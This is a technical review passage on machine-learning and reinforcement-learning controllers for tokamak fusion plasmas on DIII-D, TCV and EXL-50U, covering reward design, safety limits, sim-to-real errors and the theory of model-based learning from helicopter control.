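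PACMAN has four blocks that pass information in one direction. The first collects and checks the measurements, the second runs the models, the third chooses commands, and the fourth checks the commands before sending them on. Nuclear News gives the typical time for a full pass as about 20 milliseconds, but the interval varied among the five experiments in the paper:

| Purpose | Learned part | What determines the commands | Target or actual interval |
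|---|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and create internal barriers to heat loss | Reinforcement-learning policy | The policy, within fixed limits | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing | Tearing predictor | Threshold rule for aiming microwaves | Under 10 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Burst predictor | A separate controller | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Wave detector | Simple feedback on beam power | About 5 ms |
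| Control profiles such as density and rotation | Model of the plasma's response | An optimiser | 20 ms |

The tearing experiment used the predictor that Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained on 6,050 discharges. Given a tearing example and a stable one, it rates the tearing example as riskier about 85% of the time. The range of discharge numbers in its database includes those of the 2024 experiment, so its training data may include some of the earlier policy's discharges.

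Engineers wrote the rule that responds to this learned predictor, and no reinforcement-learning policy is involved. DIII-D's gyrotrons, which produce the microwaves, normally drive current off-centre in the plasma. When the predicted probability of tearing rises above 10%, the rule re-aims the first gyrotron at the $q=2$ surface, where its current can prevent an island from forming. The second follows at 20%, and so on. Because nobody trained the rule to score well on the predictor, it has no particular tendency to exploit the predictor's errors, though it will still fail when the predictor misses a danger.

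In the first of the experiment's 11 discharges, run without control, tearing began at 2.7 seconds, about 400 milliseconds after the predictor had forecast it. The controller later prevented tearing in three discharges under the same unstable conditions. The predictor was wrong in two of the 11, both at a lower plasma current, where an instability with a finer pattern around the torus triggered the tearing. The predictor had no direct information about that instability because Farre-Kaga and colleagues had left magnetic fluctuation signals out of its inputs. They had used those signals to label the training data and did not want the network to rely on them too heavily.

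The team discovered this weakness in experiments on DIII-D, but might have found it in data from past discharges. If earlier low-current discharges had failed in the same way, sorting the predictor's errors by plasma current could have revealed the pattern. Without such discharges, the team would have needed a new experiment or enough physical insight to suspect that the predictor was missing signals it needed.

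Nuclear News quotes Farre-Kaga as saying that in one experiment the model predicted tearing about 200 milliseconds in advance, enough time for ten passes at the typical speed. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report warning times of more than 100 milliseconds in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, and Rothstein (2026) reports more than 500 milliseconds in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*. The figures can differ because the warning time depends on the discharge and on the probability threshold for a warning. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The tearing controller needed about 200 milliseconds to move the heating and affect the plasma, so a warning of only 100 milliseconds could come too late.

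PACMAN's safety limits are separate from the learned parts. After the models and controllers have run, the last block restricts beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and some coil currents to fixed ranges, whatever the networks output. Many of these limits also exist at lower levels of DIII-D's control system. The limits protect the machine from extreme commands, but a series of permitted commands can still lead to tearing.

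Other safeguards stop PACMAN from acting. If an essential measurement is missing or invalid, the controller that needs it issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, neither command goes through, and the operators receive a notice. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggests adding default responses such as a planned shutdown. PACMAN is too slow to respond to vertical displacement events, so it can't replace the fast controllers that hold the plasma in position.

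Separate limits can create problems, as the beam-power minimum did in 2024. A policy trained without a limit may depend on actions that the limit will block. PACMAN's profile controller avoids this by including the actuator limits in its optimisation, so it plans only with commands the machine can carry out. Engineers could give a reinforcement-learning policy the same advantage by applying the machine's limits during training as well.

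## Planning TCV shutdowns with few high-performance pulses

The Princeton group trained its later tearing predictor for DIII-D on thousands of past discharges. Engineers who want to run a new kind of plasma have no such archive. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used much less data to plan the *ramp-down*, the controlled shutdown at the end of a discharge. They trained their model on 311 TCV pulses. Only five were in the high-performance regime they cared about, with a normalised pressure above 2 and a density close to the limit, and all five had incomplete shutdowns.

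### Why a shutdown can cause a disruption

A ramp-down lowers the plasma's current and energy until the plasma can end harmlessly. Operators also use it when a plasma becomes unstable. But the ramp-down may itself destabilise the plasma, which has scarred the interior of some machines, according to *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* (Chu, 2025). In a record-breaking campaign at JET, a large tokamak in England, most disruptions occurred during the shutdown. Raising the current there from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

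Wang and colleagues set limits on four quantities. Two are the vertical growth rate and the edge safety factor. The third, the *Greenwald fraction*, compares the plasma's density with an empirical maximum. The fourth, *poloidal beta*, compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field its own current produces. The formulas in their model, including an approximate one for the plasma's volume, reduce roughly to

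$$f_{GW}\propto\frac{N}{\kappa I_p},\qquad \beta_p\propto\frac{W}{I_p^2},\qquad q_{95}\propto\frac{a^2 g(\kappa)}{I_p}$$

Here $f_{GW}$ is the Greenwald fraction, $\beta_p$ is poloidal beta and $q_{95}$ is the edge safety factor. $N$ is the number of electrons in the plasma, $W$ its stored energy, $I_p$ its current, $\kappa$ its elongation and $a$ its minor radius (half its width). The function $g$ increases with elongation.

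Lowering the current raises the Greenwald fraction and poloidal beta unless particles and energy leave quickly enough. To keep both constant while the current falls from 140 to 40 kiloamperes at a fixed elongation, the plasma must lose 71% of its particles and 92% of its energy. The particles leave slowly, which limits how fast the whole shutdown can go. Making the plasma rounder reduces the vertical instability but raises the Greenwald fraction and lowers the safety factor. Making it narrower also lowers the safety factor, and has little effect on the Greenwald fraction if the number of particles stays the same.

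Cutting the heating also carries a risk, because below a certain power the plasma drops out of high-confinement mode and starts losing energy faster. Van Mulders (2024) reports in *Scenario optimization for the tokamak ramp-down phase in RAPTOR* that on ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, keeping some heating on after this change prevented radiation from collapsing the temperature at the plasma's edge.

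### A physics model with learned terms

The approach began in simulation. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 336 simulated shutdowns of SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing. They used the model to find a single shutdown plan that would work under many physical assumptions. For TCV, the team replaced the simulated shutdowns with measured ones.

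The TCV model keeps track of the plasma's total energy with the equation

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\frac{W}{\tau_E}+P_{\text{ohm}}-P_{\text{rad}}+P_{\text{aux}}$$

The terms on the right are the energy that leaks out, the heating by the plasma's own current, the energy lost as radiation, and the heating from beams and microwaves. A similar equation tracks the particles. The confinement time $\tau_E$ measures how well the plasma holds its energy. The model calculates it from a power law in current, density, heating and shape, with exponents fitted to the data. A neural network may then correct this value, but only by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. A further factor applies in high-confinement mode.

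With this structure, the network doesn't have to learn from data that heating adds energy or that a plasma leaks. Allen Wang, the lead author, told Chu that a neural network alone would need "an ungodly amount of data".

The team tested the model on 131 pulses held out of training. Most predictions over a full shutdown had errors of tens of percent or less, though the worst 5% could be far off. The team then refitted the confinement part of the model to 44 pulses with currents of at most 200 kiloamperes. It held out none of these pulses for testing, so there is less evidence that the final version is accurate in the regime that mattered most.

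The model can simulate about 10,000 shutdowns per second on one graphics processor, whereas FGE takes hours to simulate one second of plasma. The new model is faster because it tracks a handful of totals and does not solve for the magnetic field. A small neural network estimates the vertical growth rate from those totals and the plasma's shape.

### One plan for many versions of the plasma

The policy's only input is the time since the shutdown began, and its output is a schedule for the plasma current, elongation, minor radius and beam power. Engineers programmed this schedule into TCV by hand, and conventional controllers carried it out. The engineers could therefore inspect every command before the pulse, but the policy could not react to unexpected events during it.

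Training maximised the sum of

$$r=-c_{\text{time}}-c_W W-c_I I_p-\sum_i c_{\text{soft}}\,s_i-\sum_j c_{\text{hard}}\,h_j$$

The first three terms penalise delay, remaining energy and remaining current. The terms $s_i$ and $h_j$ penalise crossing soft and hard limits. In a preprint of the paper, Wang and colleagues give the limits for the last four pulses:

| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
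| Greenwald fraction | at most 0.8 | at most 1.0 |
| Edge safety factor | at least 3.2 | at least 2 |
| Poloidal beta | at most 1.75 | none |
| Vertical growth rate | at most 750 per second | none |

The weight was 5 for time, 1,000 for soft limits and 50,000 for hard ones. Some limits, such as the one on the growth rate, need to be soft. The growth rate was already high in the main phase of the discharge, so the shutdown had to begin in the region it was supposed to avoid. A soft penalty encourages the policy to leave such a region quickly.

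Every term in this reward is negative, but the policy had no incentive to fail early because crossing a limit did not end the episode. An episode ended only when the plasma reached the goal of 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules or when time ran out. The policy could therefore stop the penalties early only by reaching the goal, which is what the engineers wanted.

Each candidate plan had to work in many versions of the model. The team varied the confinement time by about 7.5% and the radiated power by about 50% (one standard deviation each), along with the starting conditions and several other quantities. Half of the simulated plasmas started in high-confinement mode. The team based some of the ranges on measured errors and chose others ad hoc, including the range for the power at which high confinement is lost.

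A plan that respects every limit in every version would probably be very slow, and a slow shutdown is risky too. The penalty for a limit therefore applied only if the probability of crossing it exceeded 5%. As written, the reward applies this tolerance to each limit at each moment, so the chance of crossing at least one limit during the shutdown may be higher than 5%.

### Nine pulses on TCV

Over nine pulses in 2024, the team retrained the model and revised the plan four times. Each round of retraining and planning took less than ten hours on one graphics processor.

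| Pulse | Shutdown plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 81101, 81102 (before the nine) | Not optimised | Disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ |
| 81635 | First optimised plan | Reached the goal, then disrupted; poor control of position and shape |
| 81741, 81745 | Pulses for tracing a software fault | Fault not yet fixed |
| 81751 | Optimised plan, fault fixed | Vertical displacement event |
| 81830 | Plan that allows for errors in the plasma's position | Low current and energy, then a current spike from another software fault |
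| 82875, 82876 | Revised plan at 140 kA | Ended below 40 kA |
| 82877, 82878 | New plan at 170 kA | Ended below 40 kA |

An old term in TCV's control software that varied as $1/I_p^2$ caused the poor position control. Such a term grows about twelvefold as the current falls from 140 to 40 kiloamperes, so it can be harmless in the main phase of a discharge but cause trouble during the shutdown. The team's model could not have predicted this because it described the plasma and not the software. Simulating the planned shutdown with the real control software might have exposed the fault without using a pulse.

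The vertical displacement event in pulse 81751 is a more direct example of how engineers find regions to avoid. The planned shape had a tolerable growth rate, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall increased it about tenfold. The team added gap errors to the simulated variations and trained again. The new plan kept the plasma wider and closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. Pulse 82875 had similar gap errors, but they hardly changed its growth rate. It was more stable than 81751 in practice even though its plasma was more elongated.

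Engineers already knew that a high growth rate is dangerous, but they had missed how easily a small error could take this plan into that region. Wang and colleagues later used a physics-based calculation to compare the two plans, assuming a 1.5-centimetre error in the minor radius, and confirmed that the newer plan was safer almost throughout. The calculation needs only the planned shapes and an assumed error, so the team could have run it before pulse 81751. They also took the range of gap errors from a database of past control errors, though the database may have included the new pulses.

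The team measured the overall improvement by comparing the plasma's current and energy at termination with those of earlier high-performance shutdowns. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the pulses together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two groups at least as much. Without the two debugging pulses, the p-value was 0.0025 for energy and 0.024 for current. Including them changed the p-values to 0.0020 for energy and 0.12 for current, so the improvement in current was no longer statistically significant.

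With five old pulses and seven new ones, a p-value of 0.0025 means that at most one of the 35 possible pairings favours the old shutdown. The two groups are clearly separated, but Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and TCV's condition drifts. They also didn't assign pulses to the groups at random, and they describe the comparison group in two ways, as five pulses with a normalised pressure above 2 and as all pulses above 1.5. For pulse 81830, they counted the lowest current reached and ignored the spike that followed, arguing that a future power-producing tokamak would have protection against such faults.

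The test also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the model, the software repairs and the engineers' growing experience. The optimised schedules were fairly simple, and all of them cut the beam power sharply at first and then more slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with access to the same fast simulator might have found similar schedules.

### Predicting the result before the pulse

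On the last day of experiments, the team raised the plasma current by about 20%, from 140 to 170 kiloamperes. The training data contained no shutdown of a high-performance plasma at that current. Before running the pulses, the team used the model to design a new plan and predict the range of outcomes. This is called a *predict-first* experiment.

The extrapolation was small. Most of the 311 training pulses had currents above 200 kiloamperes, so the current was new only in combination with high pressure and density. Experience at JET suggests that even an extrapolation this small can matter.

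Both pulses ended below the target current. In pulse 82878, the measurements largely fell within the predicted range, and the predictions for energy and density were accurate. Plasma shape control was less reliable than expected, which caused errors in the predicted safety factor and made the plasma leave high-confinement mode early. Pulse 82877 strayed further from the predictions. It lost beam power and, unlike 82878, had a tearing instability at the start of the shutdown.

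Engineers who react to failures would have had little reason to study pulse 82877, since it ended safely. Comparing the pulse with a prediction made in advance showed that the model was missing something. Making the prediction first also left the team less room to explain away a mismatch, because after a pulse, engineers can often adjust a model with many free terms until it reproduces the result, whether or not the adjustment is right.

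In the earlier rounds, the team had used new data to correct the model and the plan. The first optimised plans reduced the current slowly to give the density time to fall. By pulse 82876, the revised plan could lower the current immediately without reaching the density limit. The paper does not report further training after the 170-kiloampere pulses, so it shows the model's predictions and their errors in the new regime, but not whether a corrected model would have done better.

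Another approach is to search for a good shutdown on the machine itself. *Automated experimental design of safe rampdowns* describes experiments on DIII-D in 2022 in which an algorithm used the results of earlier shutdowns to design the next one. The method kept the plasma under control down to substantially lower current and energy. According to Wang and colleagues, it adjusted only three variables, and all the reported pulses were at low performance. Such a search can succeed without an accurate physical model, but each step requires a pulse, and engineers have less basis for judging a plasma they have not tried.

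### Events missing from the simulation

The training variations did not include the loss of a heating beam or the tearing instability in pulse 82877, although a survey of disruptions at JET had already identified hardware failures and tearing as significant causes. Wang and colleagues could have sampled a sudden loss of beam power in the same way as the gap errors. Tearing is harder to include because it is difficult to simulate and partly random. *Technical Aspects of Plasma Operational Simulation (POPSIM)* (2025) describes a framework for simulating whole discharges, with a module that can run many parallel simulations of a loss of heating or a sudden influx of impurities.

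TCV's own protection system caused another surprise in a later experiment. In their 2026 work with a neural network that chooses coil currents, Wang and colleagues programmed an early shutdown to begin when the ohmic coils had nearly run out of capacity to drive the plasma current. The shutdown worked in an FGE simulation. In TCV pulse 87970, it also began as planned, with the current and elongation falling under good control. But the rapid drop in current triggered the machine's disruption detector, which disabled hardware, and that caused a real disruption.

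For this shutdown, the region to avoid should have included any fall in current fast enough to trigger the detector. The machine's protection system set that boundary, so studying plasma physics would not have revealed it. Engineers could have added the detector to the simulation, limited how fast the current fell, or had the controller signal a planned shutdown to the detector.

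## Controllers deployed on DIII-D and EXL-50U in 2025 and 2026

TCV pulse 87970 disrupted because its planned shutdown entered a region that engineers could have ruled out in advance. Learned controllers on DIII-D and on EXL-50U, a compact spherical tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN, mostly had other kinds of problems. The table compares five of these controllers. Their rewards measure only how closely the plasma follows its targets and include no avoidance term, although three of the teams also ended a training episode when an error became too large.

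| Controlled quantity | Training model | Rule that ended an episode | Discharges reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plasma shape, DIII-D | Physics simulator | Shape error above 16 cm | At least 14 |
| Changing plasma shape with missing sensors, DIII-D | The same simulator | Shape error more than 8 cm above its starting value | 2 |
| Rotation profile, DIII-D | Networks trained on past discharges | None described | 1 |
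| Vertical position, EXL-50U | Linear models of one past discharge | Plasma 5 cm from the midplane | More than 10 |
| Plasma current and position, EXL-50U | Linear model with a rigid plasma | None specified | More than 10 |

### Pressure and the X-point on DIII-D

DIII-D's standard controller reconstructs the plasma boundary from magnetic signals and then corrects the boundary's deviations from its target. Subbotin and colleagues trained policies that skip the reconstruction and turn the raw signals into coil commands 4,000 times a second. Their simulator, NSFsim, calculates the magnetic field and the flow of heat and particles through the plasma.

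In discharge 201382, one policy held the plasma for 3 seconds, three times as long as any training episode. But the plasma expanded and its outer edge moved closer to the wall, because the pressure was higher than in the reference discharge used for training and the policy's coil currents were 15% lower in total. In this first test session, errors in shape and central position stayed below 2 cm at low pressure and grew as the heating beams raised the pressure.

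The team had varied the starting temperature widely but had not simulated the beams. Every simulated plasma cooled during its episode, so the policy never trained on one whose pressure stayed high. For the second session, the team kept the temperature and density profiles constant within each episode and scaled them by a random factor of up to 4. The new policies kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and these errors no longer grew with pressure. The team also used a different reference discharge and more starting states, so the constant pressure may not explain the whole improvement.

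The vertical position of the X-point remained wrong. Over 11 discharges, the X-point was typically off by 4 cm vertically and 0.4 cm horizontally, though Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues give 4 cm as the upper end of the range in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*. The error did not depend on pressure, which suggests a separate cause. They suggest the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point but was not controlled in training. The errors clustered around a clear peak, as a steady modelling error would produce. But both new policies ran on a single day, so the machine's condition that day may have contributed.

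Strengthening the penalty or lowering the 16 cm limit would not have removed this error, because the policy presumably placed the X-point correctly in NSFsim. Its training reward already penalised X-point error. With a shape error of 1.2 cm and a centre error of 0.6 cm, increasing the X-point error from 0.5 to 4 cm cuts the reward from about 0.84 to 0.45.

### An X-point error absent from both simulators

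Magnetic sensors fail between discharges and sometimes during them. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained one policy to work with whichever sensors remain. In each NSFsim episode, every sensor had a 30% chance of being disabled, and the policy received a disabled sensor's average value instead of a reading. The target shape changed every quarter of a second, chosen at random from 120 shapes that DIII-D had produced.

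The team ran the policy in two discharges with 33 of the 114 sensors disabled. It also ran the policy in GSevolve, an independent simulator that connects to DIII-D's real control software. The X-point errors, in centimetres, were:

| Test | NSFsim | GSevolve | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge 205576 | 1.03 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| Discharge 205580, first target | 1.47 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| Discharge 205580, second target | 2.08 | 2.63 | 4.15 |

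The average shape error was smaller on DIII-D than in either simulator in all three tests, so the policy had not lost control of the plasma. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a systematic offset. The standard reconstruction program, EFIT, has been calibrated to compensate for such an offset, but a policy that uses the raw readings doesn't get that correction. Training did include sensor noise, but the noise changed at every step and averaged zero, whereas a constant offset pushes every command in the same direction.

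Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. If the readings were always off by the same amount, one might expect similar X-point errors in both discharges, but the error in 205576 was more than twice that at the first target in 205580. The policy's network also has an extra output that estimates the plasma's shape from the same raw readings. In 205576, this estimate agreed with EFIT to within 1.43 cm on average, so the readings can't have been badly misleading everywhere. But the average covers eight points on the boundary and could hide an error of several centimetres at the X-point. Comparing only the X-point estimates from the network and EFIT would be a better test, and the recorded data should be enough for it.

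GSevolve was a sensible check before the experiment, but a second simulator can reveal only errors it does not share with the first. Neither simulator reproduced the X-point error seen in discharge 205576.

### Smooth profiles in training, noisy ones on the machine

A tokamak plasma rotates around the torus, usually faster at the centre than at the edge, and this rotation profile affects its stability. In DIII-D discharge 203022, Sonker and colleagues ran a policy that controls the profile by adjusting the power and torque of the heating beams, the gas supply and the microwave heating. They trained it in simulation using 25 neural networks fitted to about 18,000 past discharges, choosing one network at random for each run.

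They left out an explicit uncertainty penalty, arguing that predictions already spread out in regions where the networks are unsure. The reward supports this argument to some extent. It is the negative squared distance between the rotation profile $\omega$ and its target $\omega^*$, and the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\omega-\omega^*\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}\,\omega-\omega^*\rVert^2+\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\omega_i)$$

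The variance grows in states where the networks disagree or predict a wide range of outcomes, so the policy loses reward for entering them. This indirect penalty doesn't cover states where all the networks make similar wrong predictions with little spread. It also doesn't cover uncertainty about anything besides rotation, such as whether an instability will start.

In simulated tests, the chosen method tracked the rotation better than methods designed to avoid or penalise uncertain predictions. Of these, MOPO had almost three times the error, while MOBILE was only 12% worse. But the tests used the same learned networks as the training, so they couldn't measure how well an uncertainty penalty protects against errors in those networks.

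On the machine, the rotation stayed offset from its target, which the team attributes mainly to the profile inputs. Training used profiles from Zipfit, a program that fits them after a discharge, while the deployed policy had to rely on RTCAKENN, a neural network that estimates them in real time. The team knew about this difference beforehand and had tried to train a model on RTCAKENN data, but the data were too noisy for the model to learn well, so the team added random noise to the policy's inputs instead. Sonker's earlier conference abstract, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, had described the transfer from one source to the other as effective.

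Random noise can't prepare a policy for a systematic difference between the two sources. Sonker and colleagues suggest training with both, so that the accurate profiles guide the learning while the policy receives only the data it will have on the machine. Subbotin and colleagues similarly gave exact values to the critic and noisy signals to the policy.

The unexplained rise in rotation near the core began after the target changed at 4.5 seconds. The rotation moved back towards its target at about 5.2 seconds, but the controller did not contribute to this. The microwave sources and beams also malfunctioned during the session, and Sonker and colleagues describe such faults as common.

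### Vertical control and the integral correction on EXL-50U

In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) sought to improve vertical control. In a recent series of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, 38% disrupted, and vertical displacement events caused 77% of those disruptions.

A learned policy was compared with two conventional controllers. A *PID* controller, the type EXL-50U normally uses, combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) uses a linear model of the plasma to calculate the feedback that best balances position errors against voltage.

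The policy's reward for each step was the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane:

$$r_t=|Z_{t-1}|-|Z_t|$$

Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to $|Z_0|-|Z_T|$, the starting distance from the midplane minus the final distance. With distances in centimetres, an episode that starts 1 cm from the midplane has a total reward of 1 if the plasma returns to the midplane and −4 if it drifts to the 5 cm limit. The policy therefore gains nothing by ending an episode early, even though some rewards are negative. With discounting, reaching the limit is penalised exactly as much as staying 5 cm from the midplane forever. This penalty favours policies that keep the plasma near the midplane, but it does not reflect the damage that losing a real plasma can do.

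A controller can stabilise the plasma and still hold it in the wrong place. If it responds only to the current error, it always gives the same voltage when the error is zero. When the real plasma needs a different voltage to stay on target, it settles at whatever error produces that voltage. To correct this, Xing and colleagues added the accumulated error,

$$\eta(t)=\int_0^t \bigl(Z_{\text{ref}}(\tau)-Z(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau$$

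where $Z_{\text{ref}}$ is the target position. As long as an error remains, $\eta$ keeps changing and so does the command. It can settle only when the error is zero.

The correction was tested in a simulation based on a different discharge from the one used for training. The target rose to 5 cm above the midplane and then returned. In the table, settling time is the time until the error stays below 5 mm for at least 20 ms, and the accumulated error weights later errors more heavily.

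| Controller | Settling time | Time-weighted error ($10^{-5}$ m·s²) | Typical (root-mean-square) voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Did not settle | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral correction | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Learned policy with integral correction | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The correction cut LQR's error by a factor of ten and the learned policy's by a factor of more than four. Without it, the policy had twice the error of PID. Much of the policy's advantage therefore came from a term that conventional controllers have used for decades. Xing and colleagues measured the correction's benefit only in simulation.

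On the machine, the policy took over from PID during more than ten discharges. For seven of them, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. Average errors were typically between 1 and 5 mm for both controllers, and the policy used less voltage in every discharge. Because the policy always ran after PID, changes in the plasma may account for some of that difference.

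In discharge 20177, the policy kept the plasma close to the midplane until the operators began to lower the plasma current. The plasma then drifted and its oscillations grew. The falling current had changed how the plasma responded to the coils, and Xing and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to this change. They expect that the integral correction alone will not fix it, and propose a more robust design or a controller that measures the plasma's response as it changes. Engineers could also return control to PID before the current falls. An avoidance term would not help here, because the policy does not control the plasma current.

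### A linear model and an unwanted coil pattern

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used a simpler model to train a controller for the plasma current and the position of the plasma's centre. The model treats the plasma as a rigid conductor that can move but not change shape, and it is linear, so doubling a small disturbance doubles the response. A million training steps took only 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

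In discharge 12204, the policy held the plasma for 650 milliseconds, more than six times the length of a training episode. Its average horizontal error was 0.5 cm, compared with 1.6 cm in a similar discharge under PID. The average error in plasma current was about the same for both, but the largest error was 32 kiloamperes under the policy and 19 kiloamperes under PID.

The policy achieved this with an unusual pattern of coil currents. It relied heavily on coils 9 and 10, which mainly control horizontal position, and reduced the currents in coils 7 and 8, which mainly control vertical position. Guo and colleagues warn that this may reduce the margin of vertical stability in high-performance plasmas, where displacements grow faster. The reward covered only the plasma's current and position, so it did not penalise a loss of that margin. In the case of the unequal ohmic currents on TCV, a policy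 also met its targets by using the coils in a way that the engineers had not intended.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding stability to the reward, but a penalty on the growth rate would have no effect with their present model. The model's equations describe small changes around one reference plasma, so its growth rate stays the same whatever coil currents the policy chooses. Engineers would have to recalculate the model as the currents change, or penalise the current pattern directly, as the TCV team did when it penalised currents near zero.

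The policy also could not fully sustain diverted plasmas, in which an X-point sets the boundary. Guo and colleagues had trained it on a plasma whose boundary touches a solid surface inside the vessel, and a rigid plasma model cannot represent the shape changes that matter in diverted plasmas.

A learned training model can fail too. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) show a policy that stayed within tolerance in such a model, but in discharge 10311 the plasma drifted after the same kind of controller took over from PID. They use the example to argue that a model may predict recorded discharges accurately and still be unreliable for a policy that takes the plasma into other states. They do not identify the cause of this drift.

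### One avoidance term among nine surprises

The table lists the unexpected results and the change that each one calls for.

| Controller | Unexpected result | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shape, DIII-D | Errors grew with pressure | Wider training conditions |
| Fixed shape, DIII-D | X-point about 4 cm off vertically | Correction of a constant offset |
| Missing sensors, DIII-D | X-point up to 6.9 cm off | Removal of a measurement difference, if the suspected cause is right |
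| Rotation, DIII-D | Steady tracking errors | Removal of a measurement difference, perhaps with an integral correction |
| Rotation, DIII-D | Sudden rise near the core | Unknown |
| Vertical position, EXL-50U | Drift and oscillation as the current fell | Wider training conditions, or a return to PID |
| Current and position, EXL-50U | Coil currents that may reduce stability | An avoidance term |
| Current and position, EXL-50U | Diverted plasmas not fully sustained | A training model that includes the plasma's shape |
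| Policy trained in a learned model | Drift after taking over | Unknown |

Only one of the nine results clearly calls for an avoidance term, and the danger in that case is only predicted, since Guo and colleagues report no plasma lost because of it. One result looks like a constant offset and two look like measurement differences. Three arose because the training did not cover conditions that occurred on the machine. The remaining two are unexplained, and if both needed avoidance terms, the number of results that do would rise to three. The drift in discharge 10311 is the more likely of the two to need one, because an uncertainty penalty might have kept that policy in states that its model predicted well.

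Constant offsets and measurement differences can look the same in a single discharge, but an integral correction reliably fixes only the offsets. If a sensor reads 2 cm too high, the integral term will drive the reading to the target and hold the plasma 2 cm too low. Engineers therefore have to check the measurement before they correct the error. Applying an avoidance term to either problem could make matters worse by keeping the policy out of a safe region.

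Subbotin and colleagues suggest that future power plants treat any departure from the range of conditions simulated in training as a failure and activate the machine's protection. This also keeps the policy out of a region, but by taking away its control instead of changing its reward.

There are few avoidance terms partly because the teams ran these tests carefully. The policies usually took over an established plasma from a conventional controller. On EXL-50U, the vertical policy had control for only 200 milliseconds in discharge 20177, and Guo and colleagues left fast vertical stabilisation to PID throughout. A policy that ran a discharge alone from start-up to shutdown would pass through more of the conditions in which a plasma can be lost.

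## Model helicopters and small quadrotors: retraining after each flight

Long before the drift in EXL-50U discharge 10311, researchers working on model helicopters had analysed how training on a model that fits recorded data well can still produce a bad policy. They proposed flying the policy, adding the new data to the old and training again, and proved that this works under certain assumptions. Their proofs are the strongest theoretical case for deployment cycles.

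### Learning from a pilot and from failed flights

The learning algorithms with the best guarantees at the time deliberately sent a machine into states where its model was poor. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, considered this impractical for a helicopter. The first crash in their project happened when a human pilot explored the aircraft's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air.

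Their method has no exploratory flights:

1. A pilot flies the task several times while the engineers record the states and commands.
2. The engineers fit a model to all the flights recorded so far.
3. They train a policy to do as well as possible in that model.
4. They fly the policy. If it does about as well as the pilot, they stop. Otherwise they add its flights to the data and return to step 2.

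The proof that this succeeds compares each new policy with the pilot. In the model, the new policy must score at least about as well as the pilot, because training could have produced a policy that flies exactly like the pilot. The model also predicts the pilot's score correctly, because the pilot's flights supplied plenty of data on the states the pilot visits. If the new policy does clearly worse than the pilot in the air, the model must have overestimated its score, which can happen only if the policy visits states that the model predicts badly. The failed flight collects data in those states, so each failure improves the model where it was wrong, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

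The proof rests on a result called the Simulation Lemma. Take a set of states and actions in which the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\eta$ be the probability that a policy leaves this set during a flight of $H$ steps. If the reward per step is at most $R_{\max}$, the policy's total reward in the model differs from its real total by at most

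$$H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}$$

How far engineers can trust a model depends on the policy they run in it. For a flight of 100 steps with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the possible error is 1.1 points out of about 100 for a policy that leaves the set in 1% of flights, and 50.1 points in the same model for a policy that leaves it in half of all flights.

Abbeel and Ng point out that even a bad pilot's demonstrations are enough if they visit the states that a good policy would visit. But if the demonstrations never come near a better way of flying, the method is guaranteed only to match the pilot's performance to within a chosen margin.

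The assumptions about the helicopter are stricter. Either it has a finite number of states, or its next state is a linear function of the commands and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. In both cases some setting of the model's parameters is exactly right, and more data will bring the model closer to it. No simulator of a real helicopter or tokamak has such a setting.

The proof also does not limit the damage a failed flight can do. Abbeel and Ng rely on experience here. They had flown dozens of policies designed only to do the task well, and none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had before the crash.

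### How a 1% error can become a 50% error

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) dropped the assumption that a perfect model exists. It first analysed what can go wrong when engineers fit a model once, to a fixed dataset. A small invented example shows the problem.

Suppose a pilot spends 1% of the training flights in a steep descent. The model is wrong about every step of the descent and right about everything else, so its error on those flights is 1%. Each step of ordinary flight scores 1 point, and lower is better. A step of steep descent scores 5 points, but the model predicts 0.8.

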